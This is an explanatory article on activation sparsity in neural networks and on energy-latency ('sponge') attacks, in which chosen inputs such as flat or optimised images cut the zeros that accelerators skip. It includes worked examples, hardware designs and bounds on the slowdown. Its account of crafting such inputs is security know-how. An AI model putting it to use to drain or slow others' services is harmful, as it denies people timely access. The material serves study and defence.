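# Activation sparsity in neural networks: how it saves time and energy, and how chosen inputs can take the savings away

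## Zeros inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a very large number of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Many of the intermediate values in this calculation are exactly zero. Any number times zero is zero, so hardware or software that detects these values early enough can skip the multiplications that involve them. The network then runs faster and uses less energy. Engineers call the share of zeros among the intermediate values activation sparsity.

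The number of zeros depends on the input, so an attacker can choose inputs that reduce the savings. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) and *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan, 2020) both construct images on which a network produces fewer zeros than it does on ordinary ones. In both papers' simulations, a chip designed to skip zeros saves less on these images.

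### Neurons, weights and activations

A neuron is a small calculation inside the network. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's answers are good enough. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network computes new activations for every input.

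Neurons that work on the same list of numbers form a layer, and the activations of one layer serve as the input to the next. As a formula, a layer computes

y = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the input list, W the grid of weights with one row per neuron, b the list of biases and φ the activation function. Nearly all of the work lies in the product Wx. It breaks down into multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies one weight by one activation and adds the result to a running sum. A layer with m inputs and n neurons needs m × n of them. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, describe the multiplication of a weight by an activation as the core computation of a neural network, and note that a machine can skip it if either number is zero.

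The activation function looks like a detail, but a network could do very little without it. As Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, explain, a stack of layers with no activation function between them collapses into a single linear transformation, with no more expressive power than linear regression. Early networks mostly used smooth S-shaped curves. These are almost flat for large positive and negative totals, which hampers training in networks with many layers, and researchers turned to a simpler function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

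ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A positive total passes through unchanged, and a negative total becomes exactly zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), a study of sparsity in Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), could therefore count zeros without first choosing a cut-off for treating small values as zero.

If the totals spread evenly around zero, ReLU sets half of them to zero, as *SparseTrain* (2019), a paper on speeding up training, points out. Networks with random weights come close to half. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* found far more zeros in trained Transformers. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) links sparsity in ReLU networks to a drift of the weights during training.

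### One layer, two inputs

The table shows an example layer that takes three input values and has four neurons, A to D, and no biases. It lists the weights, then each neuron's total and activation for two inputs of the same size.

| Neuron | Weights | Total for (3, 1, 1) | After ReLU | Total for (1, 3, 3) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1, 2, −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
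| C | 1, 1, −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| D | −2, 1, 1 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For neuron B and the first input, the sum is (−1 × 3) + (2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = −2, which ReLU turns into zero.

Suppose the next layer has three neurons. Each multiplies all four activations by its own weights, so the layer needs 12 multiply-accumulates. With the first input, B and D are zero, so six of the multiplications add nothing to any sum, whatever the weights are, and six remain. With the second input, only C is zero, so three drop out and nine remain. A machine that skips zeros therefore does 50% more multiplications on the second input, although both inputs consist of three numbers and pass through the same weights. A machine that skips nothing does 12 multiplications for either input.

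The first layer offers no savings here because neither input contains a zero. Photographs also contain almost no zeros, so with them the savings can only begin at the second layer. Krithivasan and colleagues found between 0 and 0.3% zeros in the images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs, compared with roughly 80% in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

In networks for images, the work saved by a zero depends on its position. These networks consist largely of convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image and produces one activation at each position. Tasou and colleagues illustrate this with a 3 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 kernel. The kernel fits in four positions and needs four multiplications in each, so 16 in all. It covers the centre of the image in all four positions but each corner in only one, so a zero at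 the centre saves four multiplications and a zero in a corner saves one. A layer typically has many kernels, 64 for example, and the saving repeats for each of them. The number of zeros is therefore a good but inexact guide to how much work a machine can avoid.

### Fixed zeros and changing zeros

Weights can also be zero. Engineers often prune a network by setting its least important weights to zero. Pruning one of the twelve weights in the second layer of the example would permanently remove one multiplication from the calculation. Krithivasan and colleagues call this static sparsity because the number and positions of the zeros are the same for every input. Hardware can exploit such a pattern because it is known in advance. For example, Müller and Quiring mention that NVIDIA's A100 chip speeds up calculations in which two out of every four weights are zero.

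Activation sparsity is dynamic, meaning that the number and positions of the zeros change from one input to the next, as they did between the two inputs in the table. *SparCE* (2017), a proposal for processors that skip zeros, shows that the pattern of zeros in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, changed substantially between two photographs.

An attacker can use the input to change any activation, at least in principle, but cannot use it to make a pruned weight non-zero.

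A neuron that outputs zero for one input may be needed for another, so deleting it could damage the network. In the example, deleting B and D would do no harm on the first input but would ruin the calculation on the second. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports the same pattern on a large scale. A single input activates only a very small set of neurons, but across all inputs every neuron may come into use, some much more often than others. The exception is what Tasou and colleagues describe as the "dying ReLU problem", in which a ReLU neuron can end up during training with weights that give a negative total for every input. The zeros of such a neuron are in effect static, and it could be removed safely.

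### Measuring density

Activation density is the share of activations that are not zero, or one minus the sparsity. The first input in the example gives a density of 50% and the second gives 75%. Studies use both terms and differ on which values they count, so similar results can look different.

Some researchers measure density, the share of values that are not zero, only on the values that come directly out of a ReLU. Others measure it across the whole network, including values that have not gone through a ReLU and are rarely exactly zero. Shumailov and colleagues report both, and the density across the whole network is always higher in their measurements. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, natural photographs had a density of 0.596 after ReLU and 0.869 overall. Images of random noise had densities of 0.480 and 0.834. The gap between photographs and noise was therefore almost 12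 percentage points after ReLU but 3.5 points overall.

Müller and Quiring report density after ReLU because, they argue, sparsity arises almost exclusively there. This seems the better measure for understanding what an input does to a network, while the overall figure shows how much of the network has no zeros for an input to remove. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured a density of 0.592 for ResNet-18, very close to the earlier result. Across seven image classifiers, density ranged from 0.397 to 0.621, which means that about 38% to 60% of the activations after ReLU were zero. Krithivasan and colleagues report a sparsity of 48 to 74% for the networks in their experiments, and *SparCE* reports averages of roughly 25 to 60%.

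Krithivasan and colleagues express the effect of an attack as the factor by which sparsity falls, but density determines how many multiplications remain. If an attack reduces a network's sparsity by a factor of 1.25, from 60% to 48%, density rises from 40% to 52%, an increase of 30%.

### Activation functions without exact zeros

Shumailov and colleagues could still describe ReLU in 2020 as the de facto choice of activation function. For language models this is no longer true. Most of them now use one of two smoother functions, the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) or the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU):

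GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Both functions multiply the total by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for large positive totals and close to 0 for large negative ones. In the example, neuron B has a total of −2, for which GELU gives about −0.046 and SiLU about −0.238. Neuron D has a total of −4, for which GELU gives about −0.0001 and SiLU about −0.072. None of these values is exactly zero, so a machine that skips only exact zeros would have to carry out all 12 multiplications in the next layer.

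*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) attributes the change to more stable optimisation and better performance, while Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, describe the benefits as minor but consistent. Language models with these functions have no strictly zero activations, although many of their activations are small enough to matter very little (*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, 2025). Developers who want to skip work in such a model have to create the zeros first, for instance by going back to ReLU or by setting small values to zero. Without this step, exact zeros occur mostly in image networks. ReLU and its close relatives remain dominant in convolutional networks, according to Tasou and colleagues, who give the sparsity itself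 as a main reason.

### Costs and attackers

One pass of an input through a finished network is an inference. Its latency is the time from input to answer. Its energy is the electricity that the hardware uses over that time, and it depends mainly, Shumailov and colleagues write, on the number of arithmetic operations and the number of times that the hardware has to access memory. To give an idea of scale, a photograph in ResNet-18 cost about 52 millijoules on their simulated chip. Energy is power multiplied by time:

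E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

A chip draws static power whenever it is on, and its dynamic power rises with its activity. Skipping a multiplication can reduce dynamic power and may also shorten the running time, t.

The energy-delay product is energy multiplied by latency. Chip designers like it because a design cannot score well just by running slowly to save energy. When energy and latency rise or fall together, the product changes by a larger percentage than either one. For example, if an input takes 20% longer and uses 30% more energy, the energy-delay product goes up by 56% (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). Krithivasan and colleagues report latency and energy-delay product, while Shumailov and colleagues report energy for image networks, so the two studies' headline figures are not directly comparable.

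How easily an attacker can find expensive inputs depends on what he or she knows about the target. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute every activation and work out which changes to an input would remove zeros.
- A black-box attacker knows neither, but can send inputs to the system without limit and measure the time or energy that each one takes.
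- A blind attacker can neither look inside the system nor measure it, and has to prepare inputs on some other network in the hope that they will also work on the target.

Other authors define these categories differently. The black-box attacker of Krithivasan and colleagues receives the network's labels and confidence scores but cannot measure sparsity, which is a considerably weaker position for this kind of attack. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) divides attacks on finished models into white-box and black-box only. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), applies "black-box" to any attacker with little or no knowledge of the system, whether or not the attacker can query it, and adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge. White-box access is a strong assumption, but the main reason to study it, which NIST gives, is to test a system against the worst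 adversary it could face.

NIST classifies energy-latency attacks as attacks on availability, meaning that they interfere with other people's timely and reliable access to a service. The attacker exploits the energy gap, which is the difference in energy use between an ordinary input and the worst input of the same size, and does not need to cause a wrong answer or obtain secret data. A company that tests its hardware on ordinary photographs will learn the average energy use and delay, and may plan its batteries, prices or response times around those averages. The saving may be smaller when someone else chooses the inputs.

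## How accelerators save time and energy by skipping zeros

How much a zero saves depends on what the hardware does with it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Eyeriss v2*, describe three techniques for accelerators, which are chips built specifically for neural networks:

- Gating switches a multiplier off for one clock cycle when its activation is zero. The cycle still passes, so gating saves energy but no time.
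- Skipping moves straight on to the next non-zero activation and uses the cycle for a multiplication that matters. It saves both energy and time.
- Compression stores and transports only the non-zero values, each with a note of its position. It reduces memory traffic, which saves energy. It also saves time if the multipliers would otherwise have to wait for data.

Gating is the easiest method to build. A small circuit checks whether the activation or the weight is zero and, if so, stops the multiplier from switching. The original Eyeriss does this for activations. Gating saves energy but not time, so a sparsity attack on a chip that only gates can increase energy use but not running time.

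Skipping needs more complex control logic because the chip has to find the next non-zero value without using cycles on the zeros in between. A compressed list helps by giving the position of each non-zero value, but such lists vary in length, which makes them hard to divide among many multipliers working in parallel.

### The cost of fetching a number

To estimate the energy needed to process an input, Shumailov and colleagues built a simulator that counts arithmetic operations and accesses to DRAM, the large memory outside the processor chip. They assumed that accessing a 32-bit value in DRAM uses 1,950 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that a multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules, so one access uses about as much energy as 530 multiplications.

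*EIE* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives the same figure for a multiplication but only 640 picojoules for a DRAM access, which lowers the ratio to about 170. Both papers' figures are for 45-nanometre chips, yet they differ by a factor of three on the energy DRAM uses. On either figure, fetching a number from DRAM takes far more energy than multiplying it. Small on-chip memories use much less energy than DRAM, at about 5 picojoules per access.

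The share of energy that goes to memory traffic depends on how often the chip uses a number after fetching it. In a convolutional layer with 64 kernels of 3 × 3 weights, an activation away from the edge is used in 576 multiplications. Together these use about 2,100 picojoules, roughly as much as fetching the activation once at the higher DRAM energy figure.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron uses every input, and the chip needs each weight only once per inference. One such layer in AlexNet has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, so each input activation is multiplied by 4,096 weights. At the higher energy figure, fetching these weights from DRAM takes about 8 microjoules, while the multiplications take only 0.015 microjoules. A chip that detects a zero activation before fetching the weights saves both amounts, but one that detects it only at the multiplier saves just the 0.015 microjoules.

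Compressed activations take up extra space because their positions must be stored too. If each 16-bit activation carries a 4-bit position, the compressed list's size, as a fraction of the original, is 1.25 times the density. ResNet-18 has a density of 0.592 on photographs, so its compressed list would be 74% of the original size. Above a density of 0.8, the compressed list would be larger than the original.

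### Cnvlutin step by step

*Cnvlutin* (Albericio, Judd and colleagues, 2016) modified an existing accelerator, DaDianNao, to skip zero activations in convolutional layers. Cnvlutin is also the main chip that Krithivasan and colleagues simulated to test their attacks.

DaDianNao has 16 units with 256 multipliers each. In every cycle it sends the same 16 activations to all units, and each unit multiplies them by the weights of 16 different kernels. The multipliers work in lockstep, so one zero among the 16 activations saves no time because the other 15 still need the cycle. The chip could only skip a cycle if all 16 activations were zero. Albericio and colleagues measured an average sparsity of 44% across six image classifiers. At that sparsity, about two in a million groups would be all zeros if the zeros fell at random (0.44¹⁶).

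Cnvlutin instead has 16 lanes per unit that can move ahead independently. It processes a layer as follows:

1. Encoding. When the previous layer has produced 16 activations for one position in the image, a small circuit packs the non-zero ones together and attaches an offset to each, which is its original place in the group. With groups of four, for example, (1, 0, 0, 3) would become 1 with offset 0 and 3 with offset 3.
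2. Distribution. The chip divides the activations under the kernel, called the window, into 16 slices and assigns one slice to each lane. A dispatcher reads the groups from memory in advance and sends every lane one non-zero activation per cycle.
3. Matching. The lane uses the offset as an address in its own weight memory. There it finds the 16 weights, one for each kernel, that belong to the activation's original place, and multiplies the activation by all of them.
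4. Adding. For each kernel, the unit adds up the products from all lanes and puts the result into a running sum.
5. Waiting. A lane that reaches the end of its slice early stays idle until the others have finished. Then all lanes start on the next window together.

Because of the last step, the time saved is smaller than the share of zeros. For example, suppose two lanes have four activations each, (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 4, 5). In lockstep, the chip needs four cycles. With skipping, the first lane finishes after two cycles and the second after three, so the chip needs three. Three of the eight activations (37.5%) are zero, but the run time falls by only 25%.

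Encoding adds hardly any time. The circuit handles only one activation per cycle, but a layer produces outputs much more slowly than it reads inputs.

Cnvlutin skips zeros but does not save memory. Each group keeps all 16 places so that the chip can calculate where any group begins, and the offsets increase the memory needed for activations by 25%. *Cnvlutin2* (Judd, Delmas and colleagues, 2017) later proposed storing only the useful activations and finding them through an extra set of addresses.

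In simulations with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Cnvlutin ran the six classifiers 1.24 to 1.55 times as fast as DaDianNao, with an average of 1.37. It took up 4.49% more chip area but drew 7% less power, mainly because idle lanes do not read weights.

The paper reports that the energy-delay product improved by a factor of 1.47, and energy multiplied by the square of the delay by 2.01. Both labels seem to include one factor of delay too many. With 7% less power and 1.37 times the speed, energy alone improves by a factor of 1.47 and the energy-delay product by about 2.0.

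The same hardware can also skip activations that are close to zero. Engineers choose a cut-off for each layer in advance, and the chip treats any activation below it as zero. Albericio and colleagues found cut-offs that raised the average speed-up to 1.52 times without reducing accuracy. They caution that they cannot prove the same cut-offs would work for other inputs, although repeating the test with different sets of images changed the results only slightly.

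### Skipping zero weights as well

Pruned networks also contain many zero weights. EIE, the 2016 design by Han and colleagues, skips both these and the zero activations in fully connected layers. It stores the grid of weights by column, with one column for each input activation, and leaves out the zeros. Each of its 64 processing elements (small calculating units) holds part of every column.

A tree of simple circuits finds the next non-zero activation, and the chip sends it to all processing elements. Each element multiplies it by the non-zero weights in its part of the corresponding column. If an activation is zero, the chip never reads that column. Each detection circuit takes up less than 0.3% of the area of one processing element.

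As in Cnvlutin, some elements have less to do than others. EIE therefore gives each element a queue of up to eight activations, so it can start on the next one while the others catch up. About half of all cycles were idle when the queue had room for only one activation. With eight, the layers took around 10% longer than the theoretical minimum.

Han and colleagues report that EIE uses 24,000 times less energy than a standard processor, but they attribute only a factor of 3 to skipping zero activations. The other factors are 120 from keeping the weights in on-chip memory, 10 from pruning and 8 from storing weights in a shorter form. An attacker who chooses the inputs can influence only the saving from skipping zero activations.

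The factor of 3 assumes that 70% of the activations are zero, so skipping them saves about 65% of the energy. Every activation was non-zero in the three layers that Han and colleagues took from NeuralTalk, a program that writes image captions, so none could be skipped.

Fine-grained skipping also requires a lot of extra circuitry. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Retrospective* that an EIE processing element performs only one multiply-accumulate at a time but needs several other circuits to find the right numbers. Each 4-bit weight also comes with a 4-bit index, so half of the weight storage holds positions.

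*SCNN* (2017) extends the use of both sparse weights and sparse activations to convolutional layers. Such a layer multiplies each kernel weight by almost every activation in the part of the input that the kernel slides over. The chip can therefore take a few non-zero weights and a few non-zero activations and multiply every pair. For example, three weights and two activations give six products, and nearly all of these products are useful. The difficult part is adding each product to the right running sum, because the products belong to different outputs.

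Eyeriss v2 handles both types of layer and keeps weights and activations compressed even while calculating with them. It also accounts for the positions of the non-zero weights when dividing work among its 192 processing elements, because the element with the most work determines the chip's speed.

Chen and colleagues report that Eyeriss v2 runs a pruned version of MobileNet, a compact network for phones, 12.6 times as fast as the original Eyeriss runs the unpruned version. Most of this speedup comes from improvements other than skipping zeros, mainly more flexible connections between the parts of the chip, so the table lists only the contribution of sparsity.

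| Design | Zeros it skips | Layers | Reported gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cnvlutin | Activations | Convolutional | 1.37× speed | DaDianNao |
| EIE | Activations and weights | Fully connected | About 3× less energy from zero activations | EIE without skipping activations |
| SCNN | Activations and weights | Convolutional | 2.7× speed, 2.3× less energy | Comparable chip that skips nothing |
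| Eyeriss v2 | Activations and weights | Both | 1.2× speed, 1.3× energy efficiency on MobileNet | Eyeriss v2 without sparse processing |

The rows use different networks and baselines, so they do not show which design is best. Only the figures for Cnvlutin and EIE isolate the effect of zero activations. The other two figures also include savings from pruned weights, and no input can take those savings away.

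On chips that skip both zero weights and zero activations, the number of multiplications is roughly proportional to the fraction of weights that are non-zero times the fraction of activations that are non-zero. In one AlexNet layer on EIE, 9% of the weights and 35% of the activations are non-zero, so about 3% of the multiplications remain. An input that made every activation non-zero would increase this to 9%, almost three times as many but still far fewer than on a chip that doesn't skip zeros.

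Krithivasan and colleagues expect sparsity attacks to be more effective on SCNN and SparTen, a 2019 design, than on Cnvlutin, because the speed of these newer chips depends more on sparsity. They did not test the attacks on SCNN or SparTen.

### Phones, processors and graphics cards

At least one commercial chip also skips zero activations. In the retrospective, Han and colleagues name four commercial designs that exploit sparsity. Three of them, two from NVIDIA and one from the camera-chip maker Ambarella, save work on pruned weights. The fourth is the neural processing unit in Samsung's flagship phone chip, described in a 2021 conference paper, which uses a priority-based search to skip zero activations. Müller and Quiring mention this kind of phone hardware as a possible target for attacks that drain the battery.

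Ordinary processors can skip zeros too, but they gain less. SparCE adds two small tables to a processor core. One tracks which registers (the processor's working storage) contain zero, and the other lists the instructions that the processor can skip as a result. But a program also has to count loops and calculate memory addresses, and a zero activation does not remove these instructions. Krithivasan and colleagues found that their attacks therefore slowed a simulated SparCE processor less than they slowed Cnvlutin.

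Software can exploit activation sparsity without special hardware. Müller and Quiring cite a convolution algorithm for standard processors that Kurtz and colleagues published in 2020.

Graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are fast because they have many multipliers that carry out the same step at once, so scattered zeros help them no more than they help DaDianNao. GPUs also usually process inputs in batches so that they can use each weight several times after fetching it. Even if one input has a zero, the others in the batch may still need the corresponding weight.

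Skipping pruned weights on a GPU can take longer than computing the full layer. In a 2016 paper, Han and colleagues used a Titan X GPU to test an AlexNet layer with only 9% of its weights left. For single inputs, a program that skipped the zero weights took 66 microseconds, compared with 243 for the full layer. In batches of 64, however, it took 51.5 microseconds per input, almost six times as long as the 8.9 for the full calculation.

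In the retrospective, Han and colleagues say that skipping zeros helps in software only at densities far below 1%, whereas special hardware can benefit at densities of up to 50%. The software limit seems too strict for single inputs, since their own measurements show a gain at 9%, but it fits the result for batches. Activation densities in image classifiers are mostly between 40% and 60%, far above both 1% and 9%.

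Zeros are more useful to a GPU if they form a regular pattern or large blocks. In NVIDIA's 2:4 format for pruned weights, every group of four contains the same number of non-zero weights, so all multipliers have the same amount of work and none has to wait for the others. Developers can force weights into this pattern before they release a network, but activations won't always fit it, because some groups of four will contain no zeros. In language models, programs can instead skip all the weights of an inactive neuron at once.

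### The worst possible slowdown

A simple model shows how much of the speedup from skipping zeros an attacker could remove. Let T_dense be the time a chip needs to process an input that produces no zero activations. A share c of this time goes to work that skipping cannot shorten, such as the first layer when the input is a photograph. Each remaining layer l takes a share f_l, and c and all the f_l add up to 1.

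If the chip skips every zero and no lane has to wait, the time for a layer is proportional to d_l(x), the density of the activations that enter it when the network processes input x. The total run time is then

T(x) / T_dense = c + Σ f_l · d_l(x)

where Σ means that the terms for all layers are added up. Density cannot exceed 1, so no input can take longer than T_dense. If d_l stands for the densities on ordinary inputs, the worst possible slowdown is

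1 / (c + Σ f_l · d_l)

Suppose that skipping zeros cannot shorten 20% of the run time and that ordinary inputs have a density of 0.4 in all other layers. An ordinary input then takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the dense run time. The worst input could take the full dense run time, which is about 1.9 times as long (1 / 0.52).

This ceiling equals the speed-up that skipping provides on ordinary inputs. If skipping zero activations makes a chip twice as fast, losing those zeros can make it at most twice as slow. The table gives the ceiling for other values.

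| Ordinary density | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| 0.4 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 5.0× | 2.8× | 1.9× |
| 0.1 | 10.0× | 3.6× | 2.2× |

Sparser networks can be slowed down more, but the share c of the run time that skipping zeros cannot shorten sets a limit. Even with a density close to zero, the slowdown cannot exceed 1 / c, which is 5 times for c = 0.2. A large c also limits the speed-up from skipping zeros. GoogLeNet, one of the six classifiers tested on Cnvlutin, had more zeros than the average network but the smallest speed-up, mainly because its first layer took up 35% of the run time.

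In an example from Krithivasan and colleagues, an attack on the classifier VGG16 running on Cnvlutin increases the density from about 0.53 to 0.73 and multiplies the latency by nearly 1.4. With c close to zero, the model also predicts a factor of 1.4.

This estimate is too optimistic for the average results of Albericio and colleagues. On average, the first layer took 21% of DaDianNao's run time, and 56% of activations were non-zero. The estimated run time is therefore 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.56 = 0.65 of DaDianNao's, a speed-up of 1.5 times, while the simulations showed 1.37 times. Idle lanes and non-convolutional layers can explain the difference. Both reduce the speed-up on ordinary inputs, so they also reduce how much of it an attacker can remove.

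An attacker may also be unable to reach the ceiling. Reaching it would require an input that makes every activation in every layer positive, and a sparsity attack must also leave the network's answer unchanged. Krithivasan and colleagues say a tighter limit is difficult to calculate because the attacker's search involves up to tens of thousands of input values and has no simple solution.

The same formula works for energy, with each layer's share of the energy in place of its share of the time. The ceilings for time and energy can be very different. On a chip that only gates, c is 1 for time, so no input can slow the chip down, but c is lower for energy. If the weights come from DRAM and the chip fetches them even for zero activations, memory traffic makes up most of c and an attack changes the energy very little. If the chip skips those fetches, the traffic becomes part of the saving that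 an attacker can remove.

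## Why the number of zeros changes with the input

Two inputs of the same size rarely produce the same number of zeros, even when nobody has tampered with them. Krithivasan and colleagues ran 500 CIFAR-10 photographs through a network with nine convolutional layers. Activation sparsity varied by nearly 6% across the photographs, and run time on their simulated Cnvlutin chip varied by nearly 10%.

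Run time can vary more than sparsity because it depends on density. It is unclear from the paper whether the 6% means percentage points, but if it does, the run-time formula for zero-skipping chips gives a similar result. If density ranges from 0.47 to 0.53 and skipping zeros has no effect on 10% of the dense run time, the fastest photograph takes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.523 of the dense run time and the slowest takes 0.577, which is about 10% longer.

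On the chip that Shumailov and colleagues simulated, ResNet-18's energy use across natural photographs had a spread of 0.5 millijoules, about 1% of the average. The spread was slightly below 1% for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. If these figures are standard deviations, they are closer to the Cnvlutin result than they look, because the highest and lowest of 500 values from a bell-shaped distribution are typically about six standard deviations apart. A spread of 1% would then correspond to a range of roughly 6%.

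The energy used by ResNet-18 varied little between images of random noise, with a spread of 0.008 millijoules, about 60 times smaller than for photographs. Each pixel in a noise image is independent of its neighbours, so chance differences cancel out over tens of thousands of pixels and all noise images use nearly the same energy. The pixels of a photograph are related, so the differences add up. For example, a picture of a clear sky is smooth almost everywhere, while a picture of gravel is rough almost everywhere.

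### Photographs that are dense in every network

Some kinds of photograph produce few zeros whatever the network. Shumailov and colleagues averaged density separately for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, such as a breed of dog or a type of vehicle. They tested networks from the ResNet and DenseNet families, and class averages were similar within each family. When they added up the densities from all the networks they tested, some classes were still consistently denser.

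Müller and Quiring found that this agreement extends to individual photographs. They ranked the photographs in the ImageNet validation set by density on each of their seven networks, and compared every pair of rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is the share of pairs of photographs that two networks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.636, which means that, leaving ties aside, two networks agreed on about 82% of pairs of photographs on average.

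In ResNet-18, the mean density after ReLU was 0.592, but the 100 densest photographs averaged 0.680. On a chip where skipping zeros cannot shorten 20% of the run time, these photographs would take about 10% longer to process than an average one.

Müller and Quiring noticed that the densest photographs contained large areas of even colour. They tested this on a larger sample of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they calculated the standard deviation of the pixels in a small window at every position and took the mean, which is low for flat images. Flatter images had higher densities in ResNet-18. Flat photographs are not rare. The paper's examples are underwater pictures of marine life and pictures with sky in the background, and such subjects could account for some of the differences between classes.

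An image with almost nothing in it activates more neurons than a detailed one because of a step between the convolution and the ReLU.

### Batch normalisation and the zero threshold

All the outputs of one kernel in a convolutional layer together form a channel. Most image classifiers then apply batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel before ReLU. For a convolution output x, it computes

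bn(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are estimates of the channel's mean and variance, which the training program updates as it processes the training images. The scale γ and the shift β are learned parameters, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every channel has its own μ, σ², γ and β.

The numbers in the batch normalisation formula normally stay fixed after training, so the formula does not adapt to each image. It shifts all the outputs in a channel by the same amount and multiplies the distances between them by the same factor. If an image produces unusually similar outputs in a channel, they therefore remain unusually similar after normalisation.

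Whether an output survives ReLU depends on which side of a certain value it falls. Setting bn(x) to zero and solving for x gives this value, the zero threshold:

θ = μ − β · √(σ² + ε) / γ

If γ is positive, ReLU keeps every convolution output above θ and sets the rest to zero. Müller and Quiring state only this rule, but with a negative γ, ReLU would keep the outputs below θ instead.

When the threshold is negative and γ is positive, even slightly negative convolution outputs become positive activations. Müller and Quiring calculated the thresholds for the first ten combinations of batch normalisation and ReLU in several common networks and found more negative thresholds than positive ones.

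### One channel, a flat image and a textured one

For example, a kernel with two weights, −1 and 1, subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it responds to vertical edges. If its channel has μ = 0, √(σ² + ε) = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0.2, the threshold is 0 − 0.2 × 0.5 / 1 = −0.1. The table shows the calculation for one row of seven pixels from each image.

| Step | Flat image | Textured image |
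|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.70, 0.20, 0.25, 0.20 |
| After convolution | 0.01, −0.01, −0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.50, −0.30, 0.30, −0.50, 0.05, −0.05 |
| After batch normalisation | 0.22, 0.18, 0.16, 0.22, 0.22, 0.20 | 1.20, −0.40, 0.80, −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 |
| After ReLU | 0.22, 0.18, 0.16, 0.22, 0.22, 0.20 | 1.20, 0, 0.80, 0, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Density | 100% | 67% |

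The flat image contains no edges, so its convolution outputs are all close to zero. They all lie above the threshold of −0.1, so none of them becomes zero. The textured image has outputs on both sides of the threshold, and ReLU sets the two that are well below it to zero. The remaining activations are larger than the flat image's, but a machine that skips zeros does the same number of multiplications for an activation of 0.22 as for one of 1.20.

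Changing β to −0.2 moves the threshold to +0.1. All six of the flat image's outputs become zero, while two of the textured image's six stay nonzero, so the flat image is sparser in this channel.

A flat image thus tends to switch a channel fully on or fully off, and its overall density depends on how many channels have negative thresholds. In the example, a layer with half its thresholds at −0.1 and half at +0.1 would have a density of 50% for both images. If two thirds were at −0.1, the density would be 67% for the flat image and 56% for the textured one. Flat images are denser in practice because negative thresholds are more common in the trained networks. Further training can change the thresholds. When Müller and Quiring fine-tuned ResNet-18 on flat photographs, the negative ones rose slightly.

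The example kernel has weights that add up to zero, so brightness doesn't affect its outputs. If a kernel's weights have a different sum, its outputs for a bright flat image are just as close together but further from zero, so they could fall on the other side of the threshold. This seems to matter little for the network as a whole, since Müller and Quiring generated flat images of different brightness and found that brightness had only a marginal effect on density.

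### Measurements in real networks

The first channel of ResNet-18 behaves much like the example. Müller and Quiring plotted its values at each step for a dense, flat image and a sparse, textured one. The flat image's convolution outputs formed a narrow peak. Batch normalisation shifted this peak slightly to the right, leaving nearly all of it in the positive range. The textured image's outputs also shifted to the right, but they were so spread out that only a fraction became positive.

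To check more than one channel, the researchers compared three groups of 100 images: images optimised for high density, the least dense photographs in the validation set, and random noise. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the first ten batch normalisation steps in ResNet-18. For the dense images, the inputs to each channel had a smaller standard deviation and a mean closer to zero, and batch normalisation raised the share of non-zero values more than it did for the other two groups. All three results fit the explanation, and Müller and Quiring report the same effect in the other networks. But the comparison uses extreme images, so it is weaker evidence of how far flatness explains the difference between two ordinary photographs.

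Skip connections help preserve the extra activations in ResNets. They carry the activations of an earlier layer past one or more convolutions and add them to the output of a later batch normalisation. Because the earlier activations have been through ReLU, they are zero or positive, so adding them can increase but not reduce the number of nonzero values after the next ReLU. The exceptions are the few places where the network reduces the image size and also processes the skipped values.

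Müller and Quiring then generated flat images by drawing every pixel from a narrow normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale. These images also serve as an attack that takes little computation. The table compares their density after ReLU with that of noise and photographs.

| Network | Noise | Photographs | Flat images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.710 |
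| ResNet-50 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.473 | 0.506 | 0.580 |
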